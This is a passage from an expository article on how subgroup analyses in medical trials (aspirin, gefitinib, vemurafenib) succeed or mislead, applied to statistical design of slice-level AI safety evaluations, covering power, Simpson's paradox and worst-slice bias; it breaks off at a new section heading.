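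The surgery result is less clearly a false finding. If surgery had the effect estimated in STICH, a trial as precise as STICH-2 would have missed significance about 40% of the time. Combining the patients from both trials who had bleeding near the brain's surface gives an odds ratio of 0.78 (0.61 to 1.00), at the edge of significance. A later trial of a less invasive operation also found a benefit for bleeding in the outer parts of the brain. When a second trial does not reach significance, that is therefore weak evidence against a subgroup effect unless the trial was large enough to detect it.

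### Surveys of published subgroup claims

Famous cases cannot be used to estimate how often subgroup claims are wrong, because they became famous for being wrong. Two surveys instead started from collections of published trials.

*Evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of subgroup claims* (Wallach et al., 2017) examined 64 trials whose abstracts made 117 claims that a treatment worked differently in different groups of patients. A statistically significant test for a difference between the groups supported only 46 of the claims. The investigators had planned 13 of those 46 analyses in advance and had corrected one of the 46 for the number of tests. Later researchers tried to confirm five of the 46 findings and failed each time.

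The remaining 71 claims lacked statistical support in the data they were based on, yet most of them appeared in the trial's abstract.

*Credibility of claims of subgroup effects in randomised controlled trials* (Sun, Briel and colleagues, 2012) examined a sample of trials published in 2007. Of 207 that reported subgroup analyses, 64 claimed a subgroup effect on the main outcome. The reviewers judged each claim by ten criteria, such as whether the investigators had planned the analysis and whether similar studies agreed. Of the 64 claims, 54 met four or fewer criteria. Only six had a significant test for a difference between subgroups, and the investigators had correctly predicted which group would benefit more in only four. Claims in the leading medical journals did no better than those elsewhere.

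The criteria measure how well researchers supported a claim, not whether it is true. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they lack strong empirical evidence that claims meeting more of their criteria hold up better. Some investigators may also have done more than they reported. Investigators said they had tested for a difference between subgroups in 32 of the 64 trials, but gave enough information to establish the p-value in only 20.

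### The case for looking at subgroups

Five attempts are too few to support a precise failure rate, even though all five failed. If 45% of such findings were real and every attempt detected the real ones, five failures in a row would still occur about 5% of the time. Nobody had retested the other 41 findings, and those that researchers chose to retest may not have been typical. Bath and colleagues also chose their five pairs as illustrations and did not search systematically for all such trials. They say they know of no individual stroke trial whose promising subgroup led to a successful second trial, but they give an example that began with pooled data. A joint analysis of several trials suggested that the clot-dissolving drug alteplase still helped between 3 and 4.5 hours after a stroke, and a new trial confirmed it.

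Rothwell responds to the slogan that subgroups kill people: "Not doing subgroup analyses has very probably killed more people." For years doctors rarely gave statins, which lower cholesterol, to elderly patients, even though trials had shown that the drugs worked overall. Doctors began prescribing them to more elderly patients only after a large trial reported a clear benefit in its elderly subgroup.

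Rothwell also points out that the notorious mistakes broke rules careful investigators follow, such as planning a few analyses in advance and testing whether the groups differ. This argument fits piracetam well but glyceryl trinitrate less well, because the glyceryl trinitrate subgroup satisfied most of the rules. Such rules remove many false findings, but only a new trial or a large body of pooled data can show whether the remaining findings are real.

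The ISIS-2 investigators may have been too sceptical about one subgroup. They noted that streptokinase had shown no benefit in either GISSI or ISIS-2 among patients with ST depression, a change on the heart tracing, but they treated the agreement between the trials as the kind of coincidence that unreliable analyses produce. Seventeen years later, Rothwell cited pooled trials in which clot-dissolving treatment was ineffective or harmful in these patients and highly beneficial in those with the opposite change.

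Pooled results can be unstable too. In *A subversive view of subsets* (2000), the cardiologist Julian gives the example of beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, injected after a heart attack. A pooled analysis of 27,536 patients in 1986 found that they saved about six lives per thousand, with a p-value of 0.02, and official guidelines recommended them for every eligible patient. An analysis of 29,260 patients in 1999 found no significant benefit. Julian argues that a doctor who followed the overall result each time would have gone from treating everyone to treating no one. He would rather use weak subgroup evidence if it agrees with what doctors know about the disease. He also complains that researchers seldom test subgroup hypotheses in large enough trials, which is consistent with what Wallach and colleagues later found.

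Searching through many subgroups can generate a lot of weak evidence. Rothwell mentions 146 subgroup analyses in one trial of beta-blockers after a heart attack. Several showed apparent differences between groups of patients, but later studies confirmed none of them.

### What carries over to AI evaluations

Chance can produce false subgroup findings in model evaluations just as it does in medical trials. Suppose a model gives harmless responses to 97% of requests in each of 20 families, and the evaluator sends 100 prompts per family. At least one family will score below 95% in about 81% of such evaluations, even though the true rate is above 95% in all 20. An evaluator who then reports on the worst family is repeating the search that singled out the star signs Libra and Gemini. Evaluators can also repeat the DICE exclusions, for example by dropping a prompt template as badly worded after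 seeing its score.

An evaluator can usually check such a finding far more cheaply than a medical researcher can. RIGHT-2 needed 1,149 patients and their ambulance crews, whereas another 100 prompts may cost very little. If the family's true rate is 97%, a fresh sample of 100 has an 8% chance of falling below 95% again. If the true rate is 92%, as observed for stalking in the invented evaluation, the chance is 82%. AI evaluators therefore have much less excuse than medical researchers for leaving a suspicious slice unresolved.

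The new prompts must come from the same population as the old ones and must not be translations or light rewordings of them. The model must also stay the same, because training it on the failing family before the retest would make it a different model. Some tests are hard to repeat, since long tasks can be expensive to run and some responses need an expert to grade them. In circuit studies, a researcher can easily fill existing sentence templates with new names, but needs new templates to learn whether the circuit explains the behaviour in other kinds of sentence.

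Slices of a safety evaluation are also easier to measure than most medical subgroups. A drug trial must detect a small difference between two groups of patients, most of whom survive with or without the drug, so 1,430 patients per star sign were too few. With 1,430 independent prompts, an evaluator can estimate a harmless rate of 97% to within about 0.9 percentage points. A clear failure in a slice of that size is therefore more credible than one in a medical subgroup of the same size.

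Safety evaluations also differ from trials in that test designers decide what counts as a family of harmful requests, whereas patients have an age and a sex before any trial begins. The designers can redraw a family's boundaries as freely as the piracetam investigators moved theirs from six hours to seven. Fixing the list of slices before the test prevents this, but the list may still omit categories in which the model fails.

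Medical researchers also have a reason for trusting the average, one that evaluators often lack. The ISIS-2 investigators argued that a drug's effect may vary in size between groups of patients but will usually have the same direction, because the patients share the same disease and much of the same biology. But a language model may have had extensive safety training on weapons and very little on stalking. Good results on weapons are then only weak evidence about stalking, so an evaluator cannot dismiss a poor stalking score merely because the average is high.

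Medical trials and safety evaluations may also differ in which error is more harmful. In ISIS-2, wrongly concluding that the drug failed in a subgroup would have meant withholding a treatment that saved lives. In a safety evaluation, wrongly concluding that a slice fails may delay a release or lead to unnecessary training, while wrongly dismissing a failure exposes people to the harm that the test was meant to detect.

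## Cases in which a pooled result hid a real difference

Some differences between slices are real, and pooling hides them. Trusting an average too much can therefore be just as harmful as trusting a subgroup too much, which led to most of the mistakes described so far.

### Simpson's paradox

A single model's pooled rate always lies between its lowest and highest slice rates. A pooled comparison of two models is less dependable, since one model can do better in every slice and still have the lower pooled rate. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Suppose a developer compares an old and a new model on harmful requests taken from real use (the numbers are invented):

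| Task family | Old model, harmless responses | New model, harmless responses |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 882 of 900 (98.0%) | 99 of 100 (99.0%) |
| Stalking | 90 of 100 (90.0%) | 828 of 900 (92.0%) |
| All | 972 of 1,000 (97.2%) | 927 of 1,000 (92.7%) |

The new model does better in both families, but its pooled rate is 4.5 points lower because stalking, the harder family for both models, makes up 90% of its requests and only 10% of the old model's. With a minimum pooled rate of 95%, the old model passes and the new one fails.

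The reversal disappears if each slice has the same weight for both models. Let wₖ be the weight of slice k, aₖ the old model's rate in that slice, and bₖ the new model's rate. The difference between the pooled rates is Σ wₖ(bₖ − aₖ), which must be positive if the new model is better in every slice. Weighting all slices equally, for example, gives 94.0% for the old model and 95.5% for the new one. An evaluator can prevent the paradox by sending both models the same prompts. It can return if the test set changes between versions, or if the evaluator discards failed runs and one model fails more often in a particular slice.

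Random assignment protects drug trials in a similar way by giving both treatment groups roughly the same mix of patients. But even if the mixes are identical, the average result can combine a benefit for some patients with harm to others.

### Gefitinib and the EGFR mutation

Gefitinib is a lung-cancer drug that blocks the epidermal growth factor receptor (EGFR), a protein that stimulates cell growth. The IPASS trial compared it with chemotherapy (carboplatin and paclitaxel) in 1,217 East Asian patients with advanced adenocarcinoma of the lung, nearly all of whom had never smoked or had smoked little. *Gefitinib or Carboplatin–Paclitaxel in Pulmonary Adenocarcinoma* (Mok, Wu and colleagues, 2009) reported the results as hazard ratios, which compare how fast patients in the two groups died or had their cancer progress. A ratio below 1 favours gefitinib.

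| Patients | Number | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,217 | 0.74 (0.65 to 0.85) |
| With an EGFR mutation | 261 | 0.48 (0.36 to 0.64) |
| Without an EGFR mutation | 176 | 2.85 (2.05 to 3.98) |
| Mutation status unknown | 780 | 0.68 (0.58 to 0.81) |

The pooled result favoured gefitinib, but patients without the mutation did much worse on it than on chemotherapy. Tumours responded in only one of those given gefitinib (1.1%), compared with 23.5% of those given chemotherapy. Among patients with the mutation, 71.2% responded to gefitinib and 47.3% to chemotherapy.

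A worst-slice criterion applied only to the usual clinical slices would have missed the difference between patients with and without the mutation. Gefitinib did better than chemotherapy in every one of these slices, including both sexes and both age groups, presumably because each contained many patients with the mutation. The investigators found the difference because they had planned to test tumour samples, though they obtained usable results for only 36% of patients.

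The pooled data did contain a clue, because the two progression-free survival curves crossed. Chemotherapy was ahead for the first six months and gefitinib afterwards. Half the patients in each group had died or progressed within about six months (5.7 months on gefitinib, 5.8 on chemotherapy), but after a year 24.9% of the gefitinib group were alive without progression, compared with 6.7% of the chemotherapy group. A single hazard ratio assumes that the ratio stays constant over time, so *Epidermal growth factor receptor (EGFR) mutation and personalized therapy* calls the figure of 0.74 difficult to interpret. The curves did not cross within either mutation group. Crossing curves can therefore be a sign that an average combines unlike patients, but they don't show which patients differ, and a treatment that takes time to work could also produce them.

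The average also depended on who took part. About 60% of the tested tumours had the mutation, compared with 12% and 15% in two trials that had not selected patients by smoking history or ethnic origin. In a population where the mutation was that rare, the average would probably have favoured chemotherapy.

There were good reasons to believe the difference was real. EGFR mutations affect the part of the receptor that gefitinib blocks, and in an earlier trial 37.5% of 16 patients with a mutation had responded to the drug, compared with 2.6% of 116 without one. The two hazard ratios in IPASS also differ by a factor of about six, or roughly eight standard errors on the logarithmic scale. Chance would almost never produce such a large gap, even in a search through thousands of subgroups.

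Later trials confirmed the benefit. *Gefitinib or chemotherapy for non-small-cell lung cancer with mutated EGFR* (2010) reports on a trial of 230 patients, all with the mutation. Their median time without progression was 10.8 months on gefitinib and 5.4 months on chemotherapy, with a hazard ratio of 0.30. In a Japanese trial of 177 such patients, described in *Advances in molecular-based personalized non-small-cell lung cancer therapy*, the medians were 9.2 and 6.3 months.

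These trials enrolled only patients with the mutation, so they did not retest the harm to patients without it. The differences also concern progression rather than survival. The later trials found no clear difference in overall survival, perhaps because many patients who started on chemotherapy switched to gefitinib when their cancer progressed.

### Vemurafenib in cancers of different organs

In IPASS, the mutation explained who benefited, but in a trial of vemurafenib, results varied by organ even though every patient had the relevant mutation. Vemurafenib blocks the protein made by BRAF V600, a mutated form of the BRAF gene. This protein keeps a growth signal permanently switched on. About half of melanoma patients with the mutation respond to the drug. *Vemurafenib in Multiple Nonmelanoma Cancers with BRAF V600 Mutations* (Hyman, Puzanov and colleagues, 2015) reports a basket trial of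 the drug. A basket trial gives one drug to patients whose tumours share a mutation but occur in different parts of the body. The table shows the groups that received vemurafenib alone and had enough patients for separate analysis.

| Cancer | Patients who responded | Response rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Erdheim–Chester disease or Langerhans'-cell histiocytosis (rare blood-cell disorders) | 6 of 14 | 43% (18% to 71%) |
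| Lung | 8 of 19 | 42% (20% to 67%) |
| Anaplastic thyroid | 2 of 7 | 29% (4% to 71%) |
| Bile duct | 1 of 8 | 12% (under 1% to 53%) |
| Colorectal | 0 of 10 | 0% (0% to 31%) |

Pooling the five groups gives 17 responses in 58 patients, or 29%. The investigators considered a response rate of 15% too low, and the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval for the pooled rate is about 19%. A pooled criterion with a 15% limit would therefore have accepted vemurafenib for all five cancers, including colorectal cancer, in which nobody responded. The investigators avoided this mistake by analysing each cancer separately. *Enhancing interpretability for Bayesian basket trial designs by effective sample size* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the trial as an example of why one average may be invalid, and studies statistical models that share some information between cancers without assuming that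 all respond equally.

By itself, the trial is only modest evidence that the cancers differ. A rough test for heterogeneity across the five groups gives a p-value of about 0.09, which is weaker evidence than the corresponding result in CAPRIE. The colorectal result was credible mainly because an earlier trial had also found that the drug did too little in colorectal cancer, and laboratory studies had suggested why.

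*Molecular Targeting of EGFR, BRAF, and HER2 Signaling in Colorectal Cancer* explains why blocking BRAF keeps the growth signal off in melanoma but not in colorectal cancer. Colorectal cells have a lot of EGFR, the receptor that gefitinib blocks. Blocking BRAF also stops the feedback that inhibits this receptor, so the receptor switches the growth signal back on. Melanoma cells have little EGFR, so the signal stays off. If this explanation is right, blocking both proteins should work better in colorectal cancer than blocking BRAF alone.

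Hyman and colleagues changed their protocol to test the idea and gave 27 more colorectal patients both vemurafenib and cetuximab, an antibody against EGFR. Only one of the 26 who could be assessed responded, although tumours shrank somewhat in about half. Many had already received a similar drug to cetuximab, which may have reduced the effect. A later trial, BEACON, combined cetuximab with another BRAF blocker and provided stronger support. *Real-World Evidence as a Driver of Precision Oncology and Personalized Therapeutic Sequencing* reports median survival of 9.3 months on the combination and 5.9 months in the control group.

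The lung result also held up when the investigators enrolled more patients. Subbiah, Gervais and colleagues (2019), in *Efficacy of Vemurafenib in Patients With Non–Small-Cell Lung Cancer*, reported a response rate of 37.1% among 62 patients (95% interval 25.2% to 50.3%). The 62 include the original 20, and the rate without them is roughly 36%.

The trial provides much less evidence about the smaller groups. The interval for bile-duct cancer includes the response rate in lung cancer, so the true response rates in the two cancers may not differ. Kaizer, Zabor and colleagues (2022) point out in *Bayesian and frequentist approaches to sequential monitoring for futility* that the breast, ovarian and multiple myeloma (bone-marrow cancer) groups had too few patients even for the first planned analysis. They describe the same problem in a basket trial of neratinib, another targeted drug. Early results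 supported neratinib only in breast cancer, but several other groups had not reached their planned size.

Glyceryl trinitrate, the stroke drug that failed its second trial, also had a plausible mechanism and a significant subgroup result, so a mechanism is not enough to show that a subgroup difference is real. A mechanism is more convincing when it leads to a further prediction that researchers can test, as the EGFR explanation did for colorectal cancer. For gefitinib, the difference was also far too large to be due to chance.

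### Hidden stratification and worst-group accuracy

Hidden stratification is the machine-learning term for unlabelled subclasses on which a model performs very differently. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examines a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.87 overall, but 0.94 on collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 on those without one.

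The model had apparently learned to recognise the treatment as well as the disease. It did worst on untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis matters most. Neither the overall score nor the original labels, which did not record drains, showed this difference. The researchers found it by having the images labelled again.

To study this problem, Sagawa and colleagues pasted photographs of water birds and land birds onto backgrounds of water or land. In the training data, 95% of the birds had a matching background. A standard network's accuracy on test images averaged 97.3%, but it was only 60.0% for the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The average weighted each combination by its share of the training data, so the rare mismatches had little effect on it.

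The researchers then trained networks to minimise the error in the worst group, while limiting how closely the networks could fit the training data. Accuracy in the worst group rose to about 85%, and average accuracy stayed near 97%. The low score was therefore largely due to the standard training method, since a network trained differently could classify most of the same images correctly. Results like this led to more research on group-robust training.

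### Subsets found by searching

An evaluator can label drains or backgrounds only after suspecting that they matter. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead searched for problematic subsets without group labels. They were testing the common observation that models with higher accuracy on data like their training data also tend to have higher accuracy in a new setting, such as another hospital.

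Their method, OODSelect, has three steps:

1. Train many models on the same data and measure their accuracy on held-out data from the original setting.
2. Record which examples from the new setting each model classifies correctly.
3. Search for a subset of a chosen size in which models with higher original accuracy tend to do worse.

The search gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step to minimize the correlation. The researchers tested the chosen subset on models not used in the search.

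In one medical example, 1,800 models classified chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. The correlation between the models' accuracy in the original setting and their accuracy in the new setting was 0.86 over all 71,433 images from the new setting, but −0.60 in a subset of 55,000 of those images. For five of the datasets, the next table gives the largest subset in which the correlation was below −0.3.

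| Test data from the new setting | Examples | Largest subset |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tissue slides from one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

Three-quarters of the images can show the opposite trend to the full set. Suppose a better model loses one point of accuracy on 77% of the images and gains ten points on the other 23%. Its overall accuracy still rises by 1.5 points, and no average over all the images could separate the loss from the gain.

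A search designed to find negative correlations will tend to find some, just as the search through star signs found two for which aspirin seemed useless. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore made several checks. Random subsets still showed the strong positive correlation, and the images most often misclassified showed a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the negative correlation. The negative correlation was weaker but still present when the models used for the search and the test had different architectures, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of particular models. But the test models classified the same images that the search had selected, so the checks do not show that new X-rays from the hospital would follow the pattern.

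The subsets are also hard to describe. A group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was more common in the X-ray subset than in the full data (68% versus 61%), but the difference is too small for a doctor to use it to identify which patients are affected. Until someone finds a property that defines the subset, an evaluator cannot collect new examples or set a minimum score for it in advance.

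In MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. The experiments measured something weaker, a negative correlation across many models, which does not mean that the top model comes last. It also does not mean that any model falls below a fixed minimum, since every model still did better than chance on the tissue slides. The finding matters most to someone choosing between models, such as a hospital that would otherwise buy the one with the best average.

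## Sample size and the risk of rejecting a good result

A worst-slice criterion catches failures that an average hides, but it also rejects some models that are good enough in every slice. The risk grows with the number of slices, because an unlucky sample in any one slice is enough to fail the model.

### Power when every slice must pass

Suppose a model exceeds the limit in all six families of an evaluation, and the test in each family has 90% power to detect this. If the tests are independent, the chance that all six detect it is 0.9⁶, or 53%. In general, K independent tests that each have power p have a joint power of pᴷ.

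For a joint power of 90%, each of the six tests needs a power of 0.9^(1/6), or 98.3%. The number of prompts a test needs is proportional to (z₁ + z₂)², where z₁ depends on the significance level and z₂ on the power. At a one-sided 5% level, z₁ is 1.64, and z₂ is 1.28 for 90% power and 2.11 for 98.3%. Each family therefore needs (1.64 + 2.11)² / (1.64 + 1.28)² = 1.65 times as many prompts as a test with 90% power. A pooled criterion needs only one test with 90% power, so the worst-slice criterion needs about ten times as many prompts in total (6 × 1.65).

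| Slices | Joint power if each test has 90% | Power each test needs for 90% jointly | Prompts per slice, relative to one pooled test | Total prompts, relative to one pooled test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 94.9% | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 53% | 98.3% | 1.65 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 35% | 99.0% | 1.83 | 18 |
| 20 | 12% | 99.5% | 2.06 | 41 |

Most of the additional prompts are needed because each slice is tested separately. Each test also needs more power, but this only about doubles the number of prompts, even with 20 slices.

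In Miller's example, 969 questions gave 80% power to detect a three-point difference between two models. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in all of six families, an evaluator would need about 1,740 questions per family, or 10,400 in total.

These figures assume that the model beats the limit by the same margin in every slice and that the results are equally variable across slices. If one slice is closer to the limit than the others, the joint power cannot exceed the power in that slice. *Efficacy assessment in trials of complex and rare diseases* simulates a drug trial with two outcomes, where separate tests had 86% and 72% power to detect the drug's effect. Requiring both tests to succeed reduced the power to 66%, whereas a single test combining the two outcomes had 91% power.

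### What correlation changes

The figures for K slices also assume that the sampling errors are independent. Drug trials with several co-primary endpoints usually violate this assumption, because a patient who does well on one endpoint often does well on another. In *Multiple Co-primary Endpoints* (2007), Offen, Chuang-Stein and colleagues calculated how this correlation affects power when each endpoint has 80% power at a one-sided 2.5% level. They call the loss of power from requiring success on every endpoint "reverse multiplicity", since the usual multiplicity problem is that many tests make success too easy.

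| Correlation between endpoints | Joint power, 2 endpoints | Joint power, 3 endpoints | Joint power, 4 endpoints | Extra patients for 80% joint power, 3 endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 51% | 41% | 49% |
| 0.2 | 66% | 55% | 47% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 61% | 56% | 39% |
| 0.8 | 73% | 69% | 66% | 27% |

Even a correlation of 0.5 recovers less than half of the lost power. With perfect correlation and equal effects, all the tests would succeed or fail together, and the joint power would be 80% for any number of endpoints.

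Slices usually contain different prompts, so independence is a better assumption for them than for endpoints. The assumption fails when slices overlap, for example if the evaluator sets a floor for each harm category and another for each language, so every prompt counts twice. It also fails when slices contain translations of the same prompts.

Translated prompts make the worst-slice criterion easier to pass but provide less information about the average than independent prompts do. In Miller's translated mathematics test, clustering multiplied the standard error by 1.9, so the 2,500 answers gave only as much information about the average as about 690 independent answers (2,500 / 1.9²). An evaluator who translates prompts should therefore expect less than a tenfold difference in the number of answers the two criteria require.

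### Why the lowest score is too low

An evaluator may prefer to report the lowest slice score without running a statistical test, but that score is biased downwards. Suppose the model's true rate is lowest on the weapons family. The lowest observed score can't be above the observed weapons score, and it is below it whenever another family scores lower by chance. On average, the lowest observed score is therefore below the true rate for weapons.

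The bias is largest when all slices are equally good, because any of them can then come out lowest by chance. The table shows the bias for slices with equal true rates and equal numbers of prompts. The last column applies to a model that responds harmlessly to 97% of requests in every slice.

| Slices | Average gap between the lowest score and the true rate, in standard errors | Average lowest score, 100 prompts per slice |
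|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.27 | 94.7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 94.2% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 93.5% |

The second column assumes normally distributed errors. With 100 prompts the standard error is 1.7 points, so the lowest of ten scores would average 94.4%, which is 1.54 standard errors below the true rate. The exact average is slightly lower because failures are rare and their counts are skewed. Quadrupling the number of prompts roughly halves the gap between the lowest score and the true rate.

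Two evaluators who test the same model can report different worst scores only because one used six slices and the other used 20. A fair comparison between models needs the same slices and the same number of prompts in each.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same problem in measures of how unequally a model treats social groups. They divided 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 equal-sized groups and compared six common measures, including the gap between the best and worst group. All six measures overstated the true differences, and the error grew with the number of groups. They showed differences even when the model was equally accurate for everyone.

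Lum and colleagues give a simple correction for one measure, the variance between groups. It subtracts the average squared standard error of the group results from that variance. The four families in the invented evaluation scored 98%, 98%, 96% and 92%, a variance of 8.0 squared points. Subtracting their average squared standard error of 2.6 leaves 5.4, which lowers the estimated standard deviation between the true rates from 2.8 points to 2.3.

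Bootstrapping, a common way to measure uncertainty, makes the bias worse. It draws new samples from the observed data many times and recalculates the result each time, which adds noise to scores that are already noisy. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with equal true accuracy and calculated 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups. Without a correction, none of the intervals from 1,000 simulations contained the true value of zero. Correcting for both sources of noise raised the coverage to over 99%.

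### Ten categories with 100 prompts each

Suppose an evaluator sends 100 independent prompts in each of ten harm categories and requires at least 95% of responses to be harmless. The worst-slice criterion allows at most five harmful responses in each category, while the pooled criterion allows at most 50 across all 1,000 responses.

A model with a true rate of 97% in every category meets the limit in all of them. In any one category, it has a 91.9% chance of giving five or fewer harmful responses, so its chance of passing all ten is 0.919¹⁰, or 43%.

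A second model has a true rate of 90% in one category and 97% in the other nine. The weak category scores at least 95% by luck in 5.8% of evaluations, and the other nine all pass in 47% of them. The model therefore passes the worst-slice criterion in 0.058 × 0.47, or about 3%, of evaluations.

| True rates | Meets 95% in every category? | Passes the worst-slice criterion | Passes the pooled criterion |
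|---|---|---|---|
| 97% in all ten categories | Yes | 43% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% in one category, 97% in nine | No | 3% | 98.5% |

If the claim is that the model meets the limit in every category, the worst-slice criterion wrongly rejects the first model 57% of the time, and the pooled criterion wrongly accepts the second model 98.5% of the time. If the claim were about the average, accepting the second model would be correct, because its true average is 96.3%.

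A pass under the worst-slice criterion is much more informative than a failure. If half the submitted models were like the first and half like the second, about 94% of those that passed would be good in every category, but so would 37% of those that failed. The pooled criterion would hardly separate the two kinds, since it would accept almost all models of both kinds.

The rate of false rejection is high because the lowest observed score is biased downward. If a model's true rate is 97% in every category, its lowest category score averages 94.2%, which is below a 95% floor.

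This rule only compares scores with the floor. If the evaluator also required evidence, significant at the 5% level, that each category meets the floor, no category could have more than one harmful response in 100. The first model would stay within that limit in a given category 19% of the time, but in all ten categories less than once in a million evaluations. With 100 prompts per category, this stricter rule would reject nearly every model, including very good ones.

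### The same effect in drug trials and image classifiers

Li and colleagues (2007) calculated that a uniformly helpful drug has a 12% chance of appearing to harm at least one of six subgroups, and a 27% chance with 15 subgroups. Tanniou and colleagues cite these figures. The chance of a statistically significant harm is much lower, at under 1% even with 15 subgroups.

The figures of 12% and 27% are low partly because the subgroups overlap. Li and colleagues split the patients into thirds by each of two characteristics to get six subgroups, and by each of five characteristics to get 15, so each subgroup contained a third of the patients.

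The risk is much higher if the same trial is cut into separate subgroups. Wang (2011), in slides for the European Medicines Agency, gives the formula for this case. When each subgroup has equal numbers of patients on the drug and the placebo, it becomes

1 − Π [1 − Φ(−(e/s) × √Nⱼ / 2)],

where Π means the product over all subgroups, e is the drug's effect, s is the standard deviation of the outcome among patients, and Nⱼ is the number of patients in subgroup j. Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. In a trial with 90% power overall at the usual one-sided 2.5% level, each of six equal subgroups has a 9% chance of pointing the wrong way, and the chance that at least one does is 44%. With 15 subgroups it is 97%. These two figures also count trials without a significant overall result, which raises them a little. Evaluations usually divide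 prompts into separate task families, so they face the higher risk.

Requiring a significant benefit in each subgroup is stricter still. Tanniou and colleagues also summarise work by Wang and Hung on trials with two subgroups and the same true benefit in both. Both subgroups show a significant benefit in about 25% of trials when they are equal in size, and in as few as 7% when their sizes are very unequal. We would expect the 25% figure if the whole trial has 80% power, because each half has only about 51% power.

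In machine learning, *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of groups directly. The researchers started with photographs of subjects such as birds, plants and textures, and used software to redraw them in different visual styles. Each combination of subject class and style formed a group, so eight classes and eight styles gave 64 groups. In the training data, each class appeared mostly in one style, which made the networks more likely to recognise the style instead of the subject.

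On several datasets, accuracy in the worst group fell towards zero as the researchers added classes and styles, while average accuracy stayed relatively high. For textures, one training method scored 54% in the worst of four groups, 33% in the worst of 16 and 4% in the worst of 64. The corresponding figures for birds were 84%, 94% and 84%, so the decline was not universal.

Chance explains only part of the decline. The texture groups had at most 36 test images each. If the true accuracy were 60% in all 64 groups, the lowest score would average about 41%, far above the 4% observed, so some groups must have been much harder than others. The researchers also increased the number of classes along with the number of groups, and more classes make classification harder.

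The worst-group score was also a poor guide for choosing between versions of a model because it was noisy. Mussard and colleagues instead chose by the average score of the three worst groups. With 64 groups, this raised worst-group accuracy on new images in five of six datasets, although some gains were small.

### Planning the evaluation

Before collecting data, an evaluator can calculate how often a plan would accept a model that should pass and how often it would accept one with a failure worth catching. The table gives both rates for the two models in the ten-category example under the worst-slice criterion.

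| Plan | Total prompts | 97% everywhere: passes | 90% in one category: passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten categories of 100 prompts, floor 95% | 1,000 | 43% | 3% |
| Five merged categories of 200, floor 95% | 1,000 | 81% | 20% |
| Ten categories of 100, floor 93% | 1,000 | 90% | 19% |
| Ten categories of 400, floor 95% | 4,000 | 90% | Under 0.1% |

Merging categories makes a good model more likely to pass, but averaging a weak category with a strong one partly hides the weak one. The merged category has a true rate of 93.5%, which is closer to the floor than the weak category's 90%. Merging hides less when the categories are likely to fail together, for instance because the same safety training covered them. *Basic Considerations for the Consistency Evaluation Based on ICH E17 Guideline*, which discusses trials run in several countries, suggests considering pooling when regions are small or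 numerous.

Offen and colleagues recommend reducing the number of endpoints before trying any statistical remedy. They argue that endpoints should be listed together only if they matter equally, so that swapping their results would not change the decision. They warn against adding endpoints just because experts cannot agree on one. An evaluator can apply a similar rule to slices by setting a floor only for those whose failure would be enough to stop a release. The other slices can still appear in the report.

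Using more prompts per slice reduces both the risk of rejecting a good result and the risk of accepting a bad one. The added prompts must be new, because repeated answers to the same prompt are not independent evidence. The software library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), for comparing language models, provides a power calculation and handles repeated answers by resampling them in groups.

Dividing the same number of prompts differently can provide some of the improvement. The invented four-family evaluation used 400 prompts about fraud and only 100 about stalking. With 250 prompts in each family and the same observed rates, the standard error would fall from 2.7 to 1.7 points for stalking and rise from 0.7 to 0.9 for fraud. The evaluator could still weight the families by their original shares, and the standard error of that average would stay at 0.54 points.

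When more data are unavailable, *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues, 2023) proposes training a generative model on the whole test set and using it to produce extra examples for small subgroups. In experiments on tables of data, such as census records, this estimated performance in small subgroups better than the real test data alone. But the extra examples contain no new observations. The method assumes that patterns from the rest of the data also hold in the small subgroup, which may be what a safety evaluator wants to check.

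Lowering the floor requires no extra prompts, but a pass then supports a weaker claim. With a floor of 93%, a category whose true rate is 93% will pass more than half the time. The evaluator should therefore choose a floor that would be acceptable as a true rate, and choose it before seeing the scores.

When each slice has to pass a significance test, raising the significance level has a similar effect. Tanniou and colleagues describe a proposal by Koch and Schwartz to test subgroups containing about half the patients at a 15% level, and those containing 30% or fewer at a 25% level. Offen and colleagues favour smaller increases. In the six-family example, testing each family at 10% instead of 5% reduces the number of prompts needed per family from 1.65 to 1.34 times the number required for the pooled test. It also doubles the maximum risk of accepting a model that falls short in some family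 to 10%.

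## Judging whether a failing slice is a real failure

Careful planning lowers the risk of rejecting a good model, but a slice may still score below its floor by chance. In the invented evaluation, the stalking family scored 92.0% against a floor of 95%. To judge such a result, an evaluator should count the analyses that could have produced it, test whether the slice differs from the others, weigh how credible a difference would be, and then retest the slice on new prompts.

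### Counting the slices and analyses

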